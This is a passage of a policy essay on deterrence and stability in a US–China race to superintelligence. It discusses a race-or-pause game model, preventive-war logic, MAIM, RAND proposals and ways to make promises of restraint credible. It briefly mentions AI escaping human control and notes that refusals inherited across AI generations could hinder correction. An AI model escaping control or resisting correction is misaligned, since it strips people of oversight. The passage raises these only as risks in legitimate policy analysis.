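As the gap between them grows, the leader becomes more cautious and the follower more reckless. At a gap of 0.1, the follower can overtake a pausing leader because the boost from racing is larger than the gap. The leader knows this, so it races too. At 0.2, the boost is too small to put the follower in front. The leader keeps a 62% chance of winning even if it pauses, and it prefers those odds to the risk of causing a catastrophe. The follower still races, because doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

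Belief in a clean gap in strategic power enters the model through $W$. If both sides think the loser would keep half of what a winner gets, $W$ is 0.5. At a gap of 0.1, the leader then does better by pausing, whatever the follower does, and the follower's best reply is to pause too. The outcome changes from Preemption to Safe Harmony, even though neither side's AI or fear of catastrophe has changed.

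The model leaves out a lot that matters here. It assumes that both sides know exactly how far apart they are, that they choose only once, and that neither can sabotage the other. Even when both sides pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but safely, so the model's "moratorium" is closer to a promise to go slowly than to a ban. The game also ends when the first side succeeds, so the model can't show whether the winner could then stop a follower close behind.

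Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as very harmful, which would make a pause more attractive. They cite as evidence opinion polls, open letters by researchers and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. These show growing concern, but a safety institute costs little, and founding one is weak evidence that a government would give up a chance to win.

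### Expecting a cliff or a slope

A standard explanation in political science is that a state might attack a rival that is growing stronger because it expects to lose more by waiting than by fighting. Suppose a state now gets half of whatever the two sides are competing over and would get 30% after a war. If it expects the rival's superintelligence to cut its share to 10% next month, it does better by fighting now. If its share instead falls by four percentage points a year for ten years, it still ends up with 10%, but no single year's loss is large enough to justify a war in which it would lose 20 points. It also has ten years to catch up or bargain for guarantees. A government certain of ending up with 10% might still fight in the first year, but few governments can be that sure about the next ten years.

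If states expect a sharp threshold, the last months before it are the most dangerous, because the state that is behind sees its last chance to act. The leading state may also want to attack, to protect its advantage. But even a sharp threshold doesn't make an attack inevitable. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

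In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others. He expects many of its benefits to take years to arrive, because people will still have to test discoveries and manufacture products. On this view, no single moment offers either side complete dominance, so there is no obvious moment to strike. Mazarr, Mueller and another colleague had earlier warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side searches for a critical moment that it can't identify.

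Mazarr also reports that neither government seems to expect a sharp threshold. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a slower contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States get there first if it expects to make better use of the technology. In that case it would want to steal American research rather than destroy it. But these beliefs could change quickly, and both men wrote before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

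Gradual progress has dangers too. Sarah Kreps, whose chapter opens the RAND volume, thinks the riskiest period is the long approach to AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, with their crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She recommends moving faster, as long as governments can track each other's progress through published tests and the size of their data centres. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is the problem, because companies in a hurry neglect safety and security. His argument seems stronger, because Kreps's plan needs progress that is both fast and visible to rivals, and a government trying to win a race has good reason to hide its progress.

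Gradual progress makes a sudden attack less tempting, but the extra time helps only if the two sides use it to reassure each other.

### Promising not to use the advantage

The United States could try to reassure its rivals by promising not to threaten their survival even if it became able to. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how it could make such a promise believable. The main difficulty is that the country would have to keep the promise later, when it was far more powerful and perhaps under different leaders.

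Many of the usual ways to show good faith don't work well here. A government can spend money or give something up, but an aggressive government would gladly do the same to avoid an attack while it built its superintelligence. It might even give up more than a peaceful one, because it expects to gain more. A government that breaks a public promise loses its reputation, but a country that dominated the world might not care about that. Patell and Guest see more hope in putting valuable assets in escrow, so that the United States would lose them if it attacked and get them back if it didn't. Even then, the assets would have to be worth more than world domination.

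The United States could also try to make an attack impossible, for instance by building AI that refuses to help violate another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest list several obstacles:

- Developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably.
- Rivals would have to confirm that the United States had no other, secret system.
- An AI that refused to plan an attack might still help invent technology that the army could use in one.
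- Each system would have to pass the same refusal on to its successors.

The last of these could also make AI harder to correct if its developers had given it the wrong goals.

Promises of restraint are more likely to reassure an uncertain rival than one that firmly believes in a clean gap. Suppose China sees a 30% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If each estimate is conditional on the ones before it, the overall danger is 6%. Promises that lowered the last estimate to 20% would cut the overall danger to 3%, which might be low enough to make a war look foolish. But if China were certain that the advantage existed and that the United States would get it, the same promises would only reduce the danger from 40% to 20%.

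Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, also begins with promises. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also watch the other's progress closely and keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, they would make themselves harder to hurt by spreading out and protecting their data centres and by preparing hospitals, power grids and the public for attacks that use AI. Frelinger and Mueller give similar advice. Unlike a promise, these preparations would still have some value if the other side were lying, and they would also help against terrorists and AI that escapes human control.

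A rival might misread these measures. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to stay vulnerable, so under MAIM a country that dispersed and fortified its data centres would seem to be preparing a bid for dominance. Protecting data centres would make a first strike less likely to succeed, but it would not reassure a government that feared what the other side was building inside them. Investing to avoid falling behind can also look the same from abroad as investing to win. Mazarr's plan has the further weakness that it relies on gradual progress. He accepts that stability could end if a single, profound threshold appeared, though he thinks the plan would soften the shock.
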